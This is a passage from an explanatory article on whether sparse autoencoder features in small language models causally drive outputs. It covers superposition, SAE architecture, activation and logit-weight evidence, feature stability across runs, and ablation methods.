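# Whether sparse autoencoder features in small neural networks causally drive model outputs

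## What features are and what it would take for them to cause outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned components called features. Many features are active on inputs that a person can describe in a phrase, such as legal terms, text in one script or strings of DNA letters. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

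A feature that is active on legal text may help the model predict the next word of a contract. Or it may only track the fact that the text is legal, while the prediction comes from elsewhere in the network. Activity alone can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by altering the feature in the middle of a computation and measuring how the output changes. The first such experiments on SAE features in language models date from 2023 and used small models. In 2026, researchers questioned how much those experiments had established.

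### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called its activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes such a vector for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers pass each token's vector through a set of neurons. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream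 into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

Looking for meaning in single neurons, the natural place to start, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect one meaning per coordinate in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from and add to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

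SAEs are based on an explanation that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested in small models in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a network represents each variable it uses, which we can call a true feature, as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more true features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. These features interfere with one another, because the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others whose directions overlap with it. If most true features are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that a nonlinear readout can suppress small interference, though it also shrinks the values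 it keeps.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five true features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on prediction therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts, even without superposition.

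### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover the true features' directions from activations alone. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is one feature's encoder direction, c and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, z, holds one activation per feature. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder direction d and adds everything up into a reconstruction, x̂. There are usually many more features than dimensions. Training minimises

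‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The decoder directions have length one; otherwise training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

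The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If an activation lies at distance 2 along a single feature's direction and λ is 0.2, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.2z is smallest at z = 1.9 rather than 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with the TopK variant, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

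*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Some SAEs use the same weights for both. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. When an SAE learns the two separately, they can differ.

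*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) considers three colours and two neurons, too few for each colour to have its own. Let the colours' directions form a triangle, one of the shapes that appeared in the networks of Elhage and colleagues: red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and decoder, and its offsets are zero. An input with red at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU changes the negative values to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0). The decoder then reconstructs (2, 0) exactly.

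Adding green at strength 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87). Its dot products are 1.5 with red, 0 with green and −1.5 with blue, so the encoder outputs (1.5, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0.87). The SAE underestimates red and misses green, even though its green direction is exactly right. The error arises because this encoder, one linear map followed by a ReLU, cannot produce the values (2, 1, 0). The decoder would rebuild the activation exactly from those values. It would also do so from (3, 2, 1), because the three directions sum to zero, and only the preference for sparsity singles out (2, 1, 0).

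### Features that might only describe the data

The training loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE's features could represent structure in the training data that has no relevance to the network's function. For example, if a model's activations contain information about whether a text is a recipe, an SAE can find that information whether or not any later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They also worried that methods that are too powerful might extract variables from the activations that the model itself cannot access. They saw the similarity between an SAE's encoder and an MLP layer as a reason to expect the encoder to recover roughly what the model could.

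Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without having any interesting structure. An infinitely wide SAE with only one feature active at a time could do this by covering the activation space with directions.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested the direction of greatest variation in the residual stream before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At every token after the first, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from a different text. The model's predictions barely changed. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was 0.01, lower than for any other of the 30 leading directions of variation. Yet a standard SAE reproduced this direction faithfully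 and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it. An SAE that they trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations had two features in that region. The 593 features also point in other directions, so the result does not show that they have no effect on outputs, but it shows that the standard SAE devoted some of its capacity to something the model hardly uses.

Standard SAE training doesn't use a feature's downstream effects, so those effects can serve as an independent test. If a feature that an SAE found from activations alone also changes the output in a sensible way, that is evidence that the feature is part of the network's computation. The evidence is weaker for SAEs trained to preserve the model's outputs, as Braun and colleagues propose, because their training already takes effects on the output into account.

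### Interventions

An intervention changes an activation partway through a run, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write an intervention as x → x + Δ(x), where x is the activation and Δ(x) is the edit. If F(x) is some output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, the effect of the intervention is F(x + Δ(x)) − F(x).

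The main tests differ in the edit they make. The table applies them to the activation (1.5, 0.87) from the colour example, assuming the rest of the network is a single logit equal to the second neuron's activation.

| Test | Edit | New activation | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 0.87 |
| Ablation of red | −z·d | (0, 0.87) | 0.87 |
| Patching red from a prompt where its activation is z′ = 2 | (z′ − z)·d | (2, 0.87) | 0.87 |
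| Steering along green with strength s = 1 | s·d | (1, 1.73) | 1.73 |
| Substitution of the reconstruction | x̂ − x | (1.5, 0) | 0 |

Ablation, patching and steering change one feature's contribution and leave the reconstruction error in place. Substitution removes the error. Attribution gives a first-order estimate of an edit's effect without making the edit, by multiplying the proposed edit by the gradient of the output.

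The red feature in this example is active when red is present but has no influence on the logit. Its training would have gone exactly the same way if the logit had depended on it. Ablating the green feature would also change nothing because its activation is already zero, even though the logit comes entirely from green. Steering along green doubles the logit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes this as the difference between reading through a feature, which depends on the encoder, and writing through it, which needs only the decoder direction.

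Researchers usually find features by looking for those whose activations vary with some behaviour, and then use them by intervening. Guo and colleagues stress that observing this relationship may not show what an intervention will do, since an edit can push the model's activations in a direction along which natural prompts never vary.

### Five claims about a feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature that researchers label "Paris". Five different claims might stand behind a statement that the model uses it.

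A feature detects a context such as Paris if it is active when the text is about Paris and inactive otherwise. We can test this with activation statistics, without intervening on the model. A close match between the feature's decoder direction and a known direction for Paris doesn't show that the feature detects Paris, because the encoder determines when the feature is active.

The claim that changing a feature changes the output is causal, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that testing it requires intervening on the feature and measuring the result. Ablation, patching and steering do this, while weight analysis and attribution predict the results of such interventions. The claim is weak by itself because later layers respond to the whole activation vector, so a large enough change in an arbitrary direction will often affect the output. A measured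 effect is more informative when compared with the effect of random directions or other decompositions of the same size. A feature can also detect something in the input without having much effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they do more to analyse the input or to affect the output.

Removing a feature may change the output in a way that doesn't fit the feature's label. Removing a "Paris" feature should lower the logits of words one would expect in a text about Paris and leave unrelated words mostly alone. If a feature detects mentions of Paris but removing it mainly disturbs the placement of commas, the label does not describe its effect. Testing the fit means checking which tokens' logits rise and which fall. Bricken and colleagues did this for their best-known feature, which detects Arabic script, and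 treated a sensible downstream effect as a separate requirement from being active in the right places.

Whether the model ordinarily relies on a feature depends on the values that feature takes on ordinary text. Steering is weak evidence of this reliance because it can force an activation far above anything that occurs naturally. Ablation on natural prompts is better evidence, though it can miss reliance if other features carry the same information and compensate. Patching between two natural prompts keeps each feature's own value realistic and shows whether the feature carries the difference between the prompts. Substitution tests all the features together, showing how well the model runs on what the SAE has captured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that any intervention shows a variable to be necessary, sufficient or causally relevant only on a specified distribution of inputs,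 so a result from one kind of prompt is evidence only about that kind.

The last claim is that the effect is the same across contexts. A "Paris" feature might play the same part or a different one when a prompt asks for the capital of France, discusses European cities or compares holiday destinations. An average over prompts can hide such differences, so the test is to repeat the same intervention in many contexts and compare the individual results. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier studies in which steering effects varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

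### The models

Most of these tests require running the model many times for each feature, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features. Small models need less compute for this, and several of them also have properties that larger models lack.

| Model | Layers | Dimensions of the activation | What makes it convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | One bottleneck | 8 in Bal's version | The true features are known |
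| One-layer transformer | 1 | 512 MLP neurons | Effects on logits are nearly linear |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | Public data and training checkpoints |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | The same, at greater depth |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | Several published sets of SAEs |

With a toy network, the researcher builds the true features into the data and can therefore compare an SAE's features with them. Bal trained a toy network to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important. It is uncertain how far such results carry over to language models, as Elhage and colleagues said of their own networks.

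Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released the Pythia models for research of this kind in *Pythia* (2023). Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, and all the models saw their training data in the same order. GPT-2 small is the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters. Some newer tests have been run only on larger models, chiefly Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare trained SAEs with partly random ones.

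In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the features are in the MLP layer, and only linear maps and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, separate them from the logits. Doubling a feature's activation therefore roughly doubles its contribution to each logit, so one can estimate its likely effect from the weights and then check it by ablation. In a deeper model, the edited vector passes through further attention and MLP layers, whose nonlinearities can amplify the change, cancel it or otherwise alter it, though a small enough edit still has a roughly proportional effect. Bricken and colleagues had no conclusive argument that large activations have larger effects in deeper models, and they warned that the linearity that made their model easy to study also made their results less likely to generalise.

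## What activations and weights show before any intervention

Before altering a feature, researchers can find evidence of what it does in the text that activates it and in the weights that connect it to the model's vocabulary and later layers. Bricken and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence for their one-layer transformer in 2023, most thoroughly for the Arabic script feature.

### When the Arabic feature is active

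To check the feature, they needed a way of recognising Arabic script that didn't depend on it. They built a detector that gives each token the score

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

Here s is a stretch of text ending at that token. P(s) is its probability if tokens occurred independently at their usual frequencies, and P(s | Arabic script) is its probability in Arabic-script text. P(s | Arabic script) is easy to estimate because Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A token with a positive score counts as Arabic.

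Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active but only 0.13% of the training tokens, a ratio of about 620. The Arabic share rises with the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The weak activations on other text matter less because they have little effect on this model's logits, and most of the feature's total activation falls on Arabic text.

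These percentages measure the feature's specificity, or how often the text is Arabic when the feature is active. Its sensitivity, or how often it is active when the text is Arabic, is lower. In the examples Bricken and colleagues displayed, it was inactive on all five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, and the feature is usually active only on the second, while a third feature is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the detector, a measure that reflects both specificity and sensitivity, was 0.74.

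Bricken and colleagues repeated the test for three other features. One of them detects base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

| Feature | Correlation with its detector | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | The detector misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first token of split letters |
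| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first token of split letters, and the detector leaves out punctuation shared with other scripts |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The detector includes hexadecimal strings, and another feature covers single digits |

Some of the low figures are due more to flaws in the detectors than to the features. The base64 detector gives each of 64 characters equal probability. If the tokens of the hexadecimal string "7f3a" have frequencies whose product is one in a billion, the detector classifies the string as base64, because four random base64 characters would spell it with a higher probability of (1/64)⁴, or about 60 in a billion. The base64 feature is correctly inactive on hexadecimal text, for which the SAE has a separate feature. The DNA detector misses some real DNA. In all but two of the displayed disagreements, the text was DNA in a form such as "TGG AGT",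 where the space breaks the detector's rule.

The Hebrew feature is inactive on many tokens of Hebrew text because another feature covers them, so crude detectors are only part of the explanation. Bricken and colleagues gave no figure for a narrower base64 detector, so it is unclear how much a better one would raise the correlation.

The neuron whose activations correlate most with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, so the feature also doesn't match any single neuron.

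### How well explanations fit ordinary features

Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked these four features because they were easy to analyse. Nobody can write a simple detector for most of the others, such as those for text about fantasy games. One member of the team rated a random sample of features and neurons, without knowing which were which, to find out how typical the four were.

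The team divided each feature's or neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals, because a neuron's strongest activations alone can make it appear to have one meaning. The rater gave each of 412 intervals, from 162 features and neurons, a score of up to 14. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The explanations fitted intervals with higher activations better, which might mean that some features point at a slight angle to the direction the SAE should have found.

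This is a large difference, but it comes from a single rater who was one of the paper's authors. The sample also left out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features, which were active on almost no text or none. Part of the score depends on whether the tokens that a feature promotes fit the explanation, so it doesn't measure activations alone.

A language model can do the same job on a larger scale. OpenAI researchers introduced a procedure for neurons, which Cunningham and colleagues applied to features in Pythia-70M in 2023. They recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 fragments of web text and asked GPT-4 to explain the feature from five of the fragments that activated it most. GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted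 and actual activations.

The first five features in the SAE for layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it. The one that scored 0.19 was for legal terms and court cases, which sounds just as clear. A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-3.5 predicted badly from a good description.

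On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and components from older statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, and in the final layer they were barely ahead. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the explanations only on random fragments, scores were much lower for every method, although the features kept their lead in the early layers. They suggested that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

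Bricken and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in much the same way on the one-layer transformer, with 540 predictions per feature drawn from the whole range of activations. Claude also predicted feature activations much better than neuron activations.

### Whether features are active on new text of the same kind

An explanation of a feature can fit every text that activates it and still be misleading, if similar text doesn't activate it. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia-70M that is active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Separate features are active on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

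Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts on which it was active and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, without giving it an explanation of the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it is active. Their most detailed results are for an SAE with about a million features on Gemma-2-2B. Among 1,347 features with very good scores on an automated explanation test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

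The new texts could have been at fault, so people reviewed them in a blinded check. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% of excerpts that had activated it.

Only about 6% of the well-explained features failed badly, but the test covered just 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rarely active and those that became inactive when the excerpts were shortened, so the remaining features were probably simpler than average. Sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from an average of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M showed the same decline with size.

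One known cause is that the SAE has learned a narrower feature for part of the same topic. A mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature, because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over two. Ablating the mathematics feature would then show nothing about how the model handles algebra.

### Logit weights

Activations show what turns a feature on. To estimate how the feature then affects the output, Bricken and colleagues computed a logit weight for each token in the vocabulary. They multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the MLP layer's output weights, then by a linear approximation to layer normalisation, and then by the unembedding matrix. Each logit weight estimates how much one unit of the feature's activation adds to that token's logit.

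A made-up model with two MLP neurons, a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens shows how this works. The tokens are an Arabic letter, "the" and the full stop. Let the feature's decoder direction be (0.6, 0.8), so that one unit of activation adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. If the neurons' output weights are (0, 5, 0) and (5, 0, 2.5), the MLP layer adds

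0.6 × (0, 5, 0) + 0.8 × (5, 0, 2.5) = (4, 3, 2)

to the residual stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by a measure of their spread. Subtracting the mean, 3, gives (1, 0, −1). The spread depends on everything else in the stream and changes from token to token, so the approximation uses a constant instead. With a constant of 2, the result is (0.5, 0, −0.5).

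The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and the dot product with that vector gives the logit weight.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit weight | Change in logit at activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic letter | (4, 1, −2) | 3 | +6 |
| "the" | (1, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop | (−1, 2, 1) | −1 | −2 |

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shifted each feature's weights to make their median zero. In this example, the median was already zero.

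For the real Arabic feature, most of the vocabulary has weights near zero. A much smaller cluster has large positive weights, and it consists of Arabic characters and the tokens that begin split Arabic letters. The SAE was trained without regard to these effects on the output, so their match with the text that activates the feature is independent evidence.

Logit weights can still overestimate how much the model uses a feature, and Bricken and colleagues gave three possible reasons. First, the feature's activations may be too small to matter. At an activation of 0.05, the logit of the Arabic letter in the example rises by only 0.15. Second, the feature may be active only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. If the rest of the model puts the letter's logit 15 below that of "the", a gain of 6 still leaves it 9 below, which makes the letter about 1/8,000 as probable.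 Third, the approximation to layer normalisation may be poor. If the true spread at some token is 8 instead of 2, the gain shrinks from 6 to 1.5.

Ruling these out requires running the model on real text. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature by ablating it and by holding it at a high value, and both results were consistent with its weights.

### The same features in a second model

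Asking what features cause would make little sense if they were accidents of one training run, so Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained another SAE on its activations. For each feature in the first SAE, they found the feature in the second whose activations were most similar. The correlation with the best match was 0.91 for the Arabic feature and between 0.85 and 0.92 for the DNA, Hebrew and base64 features. The median best-match correlation was 0.72 for all features, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

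These results suggest that the features are not unique to one model, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features drive outputs. Both transformers learned from the same data, so a feature that merely described the data could easily appear in both.

Similar effects would be stronger evidence than similar activations, but the logit weights of the two Arabic features had a correlation of only 0.23. The large weights on Arabic tokens matched, but thousands of other tokens had small weights that looked like noise and lowered the correlation. Bricken and colleagues attributed these small weights to interference between features in superposition. Another pair of features is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that appears in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated, even though both features strongly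 promote the full stop that comes next.

To avoid most of this noise, Bricken and colleagues then multiplied each feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Pairs of features with similar activations usually had similar products, so they appeared to help predict the same tokens. This is better evidence that the two models use similar features, although it still relies on estimated rather than measured effects.

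Later work complicated this picture by changing only the SAE's random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE on Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. They concluded that researchers should treat an SAE as a useful way to break up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the kind Bricken and colleagues trained, were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

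Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. In ReLU SAEs the stable share was 76% to 81%, but those SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

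Stable features also mattered more to the model's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions that left out some features, omitting stable ones raised the prediction loss far more than omitting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to lie in a part of the activation space that was much the same in every SAE, but each SAE seemed to divide that part differently. An unstable feature may therefore be one of several possible descriptions of something real, which makes it harder to say that the model uses that particular feature.

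### Predicting what a feature promotes from when it is active

A good explanation of when a feature is active should also help predict which tokens the feature promotes. Bricken and colleagues tested this by giving Claude explanations it had written from activations alone and asking it to predict whether the feature should make a given token more likely. Half of the tokens were among those with the highest logit weights, and the other half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

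Individual features can match more closely than this average suggests. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in an SAE with 512 features and three in an SAE with 4,096. One of the three is active mainly on digits. It promotes nearly the same tokens as the main base64 feature but has much lower weights for digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so a digit that is its own token is never followed by another digit. The weights would probably not have this pattern if the feature played no part in predicting base64 text.

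Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that, in deeper models, a feature's activations and its effects often need different descriptions. They compared descriptions written from the texts that activate a feature with descriptions written from its highest and lowest logit weights. To test how well a description captured the feature's effect on output, they steered the model with the feature, gave a language model the description, and asked it to pick the resulting text from three sets, two of which came from random features.

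For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions based on activations led to the right choice 49% of the time and those based on weights 57%, compared with 33% by chance. However, the descriptions based on activations were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 small.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2-2B features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For most of the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two complemented each other. One feature in their paper is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so someone who knew only its activations would predict the wrong tokens. The sample contained only descriptions that had already passed tests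 on both inputs and outputs, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

The weights can also reveal gaps in the activation data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B features that a public database listed as never active and wrote prompts based on the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of those from the residual stream, in most cases with only a start-of-text marker and one token.

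### Weights in deeper models

Liu and Deng extended weight analysis to deeper models in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026). A single multiplication can't trace a feature's effect through many nonlinear layers, so they looked only at the feature's direct connections. These included connections through attention, in which each token's position has a query vector and a key vector. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more information moves between them.

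| Direction | Weights it is multiplied by | What the result predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
| Decoder | Unembedding matrix | Which output tokens the feature promotes |
| Decoder | Next layer's query weights | What the feature's position attends to |
| Decoder | Next layer's key weights | How strongly later positions attend to the feature's position |

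The encoder and decoder need to be analyzed separately because they often point in different directions. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two in another one-layer model.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are close to one another in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B met these conditions for output tokens when Liu and Deng set the cut-offs at the median of one layer. Looser cut-offs raised the figure to 50%, and stricter ones lowered it to 10%. Even with the looser cut-offs, the tokens that many features directly promote do not clearly show what those features do.

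The results also depend on the model's design. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promoted a coherent set of output tokens, but many responded to a coherent set of input tokens. Later layers showed the reverse. Gemma-2 models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and both measures were high in their first and last layers and lower in between. Liu and Deng didn't examine the small models, but GPT-2 small shares one matrix, like Gemma-2, while the Pythia models have two, like Llama-3.1. Logit weights may therefore reveal little about early features in Pythia.

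They checked their predictions by ablation, though only in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For up to 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text on which the feature was most active, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of the feature's highest-scoring token. They did the same with a comparison feature that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of tokens. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for comparison features.

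This test is easier to pass than it looks from the percentages. The token was selected using the semantic feature's weights, so there was no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect it. Liu and Deng also matched the lengths of the two decoder directions but not the activations. They used the text on which the semantic feature was most active, so ablating that feature probably changed the residual stream more than ablating the comparison feature did. The test does show that the predicted effect usually survives the layers in between, which could not have been established from the weights alone.

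The predictions about attention held up about as well. Some features had query vectors that, according to the weights, should direct nearly all of a head's attention to a few keys. In 93% to 100% of pairs, ablating one of these features changed that head's attention more than ablating a comparison feature did. For features whose key vectors should attract attention from many queries, the figure was 88% to 98%, but the changes were only around 0.001 of a later position's attention. Both tests measured attention in the next layer, not the model's output. Ablation can't test the predictions about input tokens, because it removes what a feature adds to the stream without changing what activates the feature.

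### Claims that still need an intervention

Of the five claims about a feature, this evidence comes closest to settling the claim about detection. The Arabic feature clearly detects Arabic script, though it misses some Arabic text that other features detect. The evidence for an ordinary feature is usually weaker and rests on an explanation that a language model wrote from a few examples.

Researchers can use the weights to predict whether a feature affects the output and whether that effect fits the feature's label. These predictions are more reliable in the one-layer model than in Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small, where an effect must also pass through later layers.

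Even in the one-layer model, activations and weights don't establish that the model relies on the feature. If the attention layer already made an Arabic letter almost certain to follow another Arabic letter, the Arabic feature could have the same activations and logit weights, but removing it would barely change the prediction. Weights also can't show whether a feature's effect is consistent across contexts. Each feature has only one set of them, so the analysis predicts the same pattern of promoted tokens wherever the feature is active.

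## Removing a feature from the computation

The logit weights predict that removing the Arabic feature should lower the logits of Arabic tokens. Ablation tests such predictions by removing a feature partway through a run and letting the rest of the model continue without it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs.
2. Encode the activation x at each token to get the feature activations.
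3. Set one feature's activation z to zero, which means replacing x with x − z·d, where d is the feature's decoder direction.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation.
5. Compare the logits or the loss with those of an unedited run.

The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that came next. It can stay the same even when the logits change. For example, if ablation lowers every logit by 1, the probabilities don't change. The effect appears one token after the feature, because the model's output at each token is a prediction of the next one. If a feature is active on the second of three tokens, ablating it there changes the prediction of the third.

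Every feature needs its own run on every text, so researchers with thousands of features to test often estimate the results from gradients instead.

### Choices that change the answer

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the reconstruction error for the effect of the feature. In the colour example, the logit equalled the second number of the activation, so removing red should leave the logit unchanged. But the change we measure depends on which two runs we compare.

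| Unedited run | Ablated run | Logits | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation (1.5, 0.87) | Original minus red (0, 0.87) | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0 |
| Reconstruction (1.5, 0) | Reconstruction without red (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Original activation (1.5, 0.87) | Reconstruction without red (0, 0) | 0.87 and 0 | −0.87 |

The comparison in the last row is wrong because its entire effect comes from the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature from the original activation, as in the first row, so the error is present in both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares two reconstructions, as in the second row, so the error is absent from both. The two methods agree here because the logit is a linear function of the activation. In a deeper model their results can differ, because the later layers start from the real activation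 in the first method and from an imperfect copy in the second.

Zero is a reasonable replacement value for most SAE features, because most features are inactive on most text. Zero is harder to justify for attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) and MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for these components. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers into states they don't normally enter, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024).

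The main alternatives to zero ablation are mean ablation, which replaces the feature's activation with its average over a set of texts, and resample ablation, which replaces it with the feature's activation on another text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using the constant that least harms the model's performance. They reasoned that replacing a component's output both deletes information and disrupts later layers with a value that doesn't fit the rest of the input. In their experiments, this disruption accounted for most of the measured effect of zero, mean and resample ablation.

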